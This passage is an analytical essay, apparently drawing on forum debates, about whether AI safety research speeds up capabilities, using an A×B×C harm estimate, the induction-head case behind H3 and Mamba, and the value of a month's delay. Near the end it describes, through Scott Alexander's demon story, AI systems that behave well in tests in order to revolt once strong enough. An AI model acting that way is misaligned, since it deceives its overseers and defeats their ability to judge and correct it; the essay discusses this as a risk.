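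*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. It argues that capabilities research gives clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast took about a week to produce, and the paper warns that the underlying model is highly uncertain. The forecast is compatible with Cirstea's observation, which is about results so far.

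If the speedups are that large, it matters a great deal which field speeds up first. Suppose capabilities research becomes ten times faster in January and safety research does in July. In those six months, capabilities researchers would make 60 months of progress at the old pace, and safety researchers would make six. If safety research sped up first, the figures would be reversed.

None of this gives safety researchers a good reason to speed up AI in general. As one forum commenter pointed out, if they want a better research assistant, they could wait six months for one. They would gain only from the selective speedup that Greenblatt and Stastny hope for.

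### Multiplying three guesses

A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* offered a simple way to estimate the cost of safety research that speeds up capabilities:

Harm as a share of the benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. The commenter used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly safety is defined. B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10.

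The result is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01 with the narrow definition of safety and 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1 with the broad one. The side effects would therefore cancel 1% to 10% of the good that safety research does.

In the narrow case, a month's work by every safety researcher brings AI forward by a thousandth of a month, or about 43 minutes. Because C is 10, that does as much harm as losing about seven hours of safety research. In the broad case, AI arrives about seven hours sooner, which does as much harm as losing three days of safety research.

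The commenter thought the true figure was closer to 1%, because research accounts for perhaps less than 30% of progress toward advanced AI, and the rest comes from things like more computing power and experience with products. The commenter also guessed that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%. Taken literally, four times as bad would mean losing 120% of the field's output, which is impossible. But even at twice as bad, safety researchers would give up 60% of their progress to prevent a harm worth at most 10% of it.

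The answer changes quickly with the guesses:

| A (share of researchers) | B (relative effect on capabilities) | C (harm of a month) | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 1 |

People disagree most about B. The commenter believed that others in the field would put it closer to 100%, and closer to 1,000% for the alignment work they considered good. A figure above 100% isn't absurd, since someone trying to understand how models work might find a more useful idea than someone adjusting an existing product. The commenter agreed that at 1,000%, the side effects would be a major consideration in choosing projects.

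The estimate also assumes that safety research makes people safer. If the research achieves only a tenth of what the commenter assumed, the harm in the broad case equals the benefit. The commenter suspected that many critics really believe the research doesn't help, and thought they should argue that instead, since such research would be a poor use of time even without side effects. That is reasonable, but side effects would still matter because they could make useless research harmful.

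### People and projects far from the average

An average can hide a few projects that do nearly all the harm. Suppose 99 of 100 equally useful safety projects have no effect on capabilities, while the other speeds them up ten times as much as direct capabilities work would. B is then 10% on average, so in the broad case the harm is only a tenth of the benefit. But dropping that one project would remove all the harm and lose only 1% of the safety progress. The commenter's estimate is a good argument against avoiding whole areas of research, but it offers little reassurance to a researcher with a particular reason to worry about her own project.

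In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that OpenAI and Anthropic made a huge share of the last decade's progress in capabilities, and that safety researchers were closely involved with both. On this view, an estimate of the safety community's effect on capabilities will be far too low if it leaves out the community's role in helping to found leading companies.

Suppose safety researchers are 1% of the field but caused 20% of its capabilities progress by helping to start these companies. Then B is 2,000% and, with C at 10, the harm is twice the benefit. If other companies would have made three-quarters of that progress anyway, the harm falls to half the benefit. Both results are far from the original 1%.

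Someone in the same discussion replied that this history is a poor guide to the future. Few machine-learning researchers used to take AGI seriously, so many of the few people trying to build it were safety researchers. Many more people now work on it, so one more person who joins out of concern for safety should make less difference. The critic answered that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still matter more than those who follow fashion, because they work out what to build next.

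Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, makes a similar case about public discussion. Cameron D. thinks questions with many connected parts have more plausible lines of thought than even experts will have explored. On such questions, Cameron D. thinks safety researchers are wrong to assume, as they often do, that specialists at AI companies have already thought of anything they might say about capabilities.

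The safety community's training programmes don't seem to produce many capabilities researchers. According to figures quoted in one discussion, 49% of alumni of MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, were working on alignment or control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% were working on capabilities. These figures are reassuring about the typical trainee, but they wouldn't reveal the main danger if it is that one person in a thousand starts a leading company.

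### An interpretability finding that helped design a model

Interpretability provides one of the clearer examples of safety research helping capabilities. Researchers at Anthropic studied induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. If a text mentions "Maria Lopez" and later "Maria", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lopez" next.

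In late 2022, researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo wanted to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer compares every word in a text with the others through a process called attention, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. State space models need less computation for long texts but were worse at language. To find out why, the researchers gave these models two artificial tasks, one of which tested for the behaviour of induction heads. The models struggled to recall earlier words and to compare words across a text.

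The researchers then designed a new component, H3, to do both. A small model that combined H3 with two layers of attention predicted web text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. A year later, one of the researchers helped develop Mamba, a better-known design that builds on H3.

Here a finding about how models work became a test that helped engineers build a better model. But the idea also came from the second task, associative recall, which had been in use since at least 2014 and tests a similar ability. The researchers might therefore have found the same weakness without any interpretability research. AI companies rarely disclose the design of their frontier models, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner any of those models arrived because of H3.

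One case isn't enough to estimate B, especially one that people noticed because it had a side effect. A better method would be to take a random sample of interpretability papers and trace which capabilities papers used their results. The 104 interpretability papers in the LessWrong data would be a good starting point.

### What a month of delay is worth

C, the harm of losing a month, depends on how people would use it. The commenter's figure of 10 assumes that time helps several other kinds of preparation as well as safety research. The commenter thought the figure had been much lower when few people were preparing, and would rise as the rest of the world responded to AI.

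There are signs of that response. In 2026, senior figures at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". If governments and researchers are now working on such tools, an extra month could let them finish the tools in time. Raising C from 10 to 30 would raise the harm from 1–10% of the benefit to 3–30%, enough to affect a close decision between two projects.

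But a statement makes time more valuable only if people act on it. A month of delay helps a pseudonymous poster only if her forum uses it to protect her, such as by restricting bulk downloads. Delay also postpones whatever good the next models would do, such as helping doctors with difficult diagnoses. The formula includes this loss only if whoever chooses C subtracts it.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives another reason to want more time. He thinks each idea in alignment research depends on the last, whereas many people can work on capabilities at once. If that is right, hiring more alignment researchers can't make up for a lost year. A critic replied that theories about minds go wrong without experiments on real systems, so alignment can't advance far ahead of capabilities. The LessWrong data show that theorists can publish without frontier models, but not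 whether their theories are correct.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker goes further. He thinks alignment research is just capabilities research that fixes particular bugs, much as engineers make aeroplanes safer by finding out why they crash. He doesn't expect researchers to discover anything deep without contact with the systems concerned. Decker is criticising AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI at a high level of capability, use it for alignment research and only then continue. Scott Alexander quotes and disputes the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*.

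But a pause of this kind would deprive researchers only of the next systems, and they would still have very capable ones to study. Alexander replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker, beat him until he learns to behave, and plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. The demons can learn little from his good behaviour so far about what the copies will do once they are strong enough to revolt. Aeroplanes don't behave well in tests in order to crash later, so Decker's comparison fails for the danger that most worries people who want a pause.

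The timing of a delay matters too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from safety progress and the ability to evaluate risks. The three work best together. A month's pause is worth more when tests have just revealed a danger and researchers have a promising way to fix it than when nobody knows what to look for. A safety project that uses up a month now may therefore do less harm than one that uses up a month later.

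Funders also have to decide how much to spend on trying to delay AI. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) is a debate between two forum writers about whether money should go to alignment research or to slowing AI down. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together. However, the two causes can conflict when alignment research has side effects. Suppose governments limit how much computing power companies may use to train a model, and an interpretability finding then leads to a design that needs only half as much for the same result. Companies could then legally train models as capable as those that used to require twice the limit.
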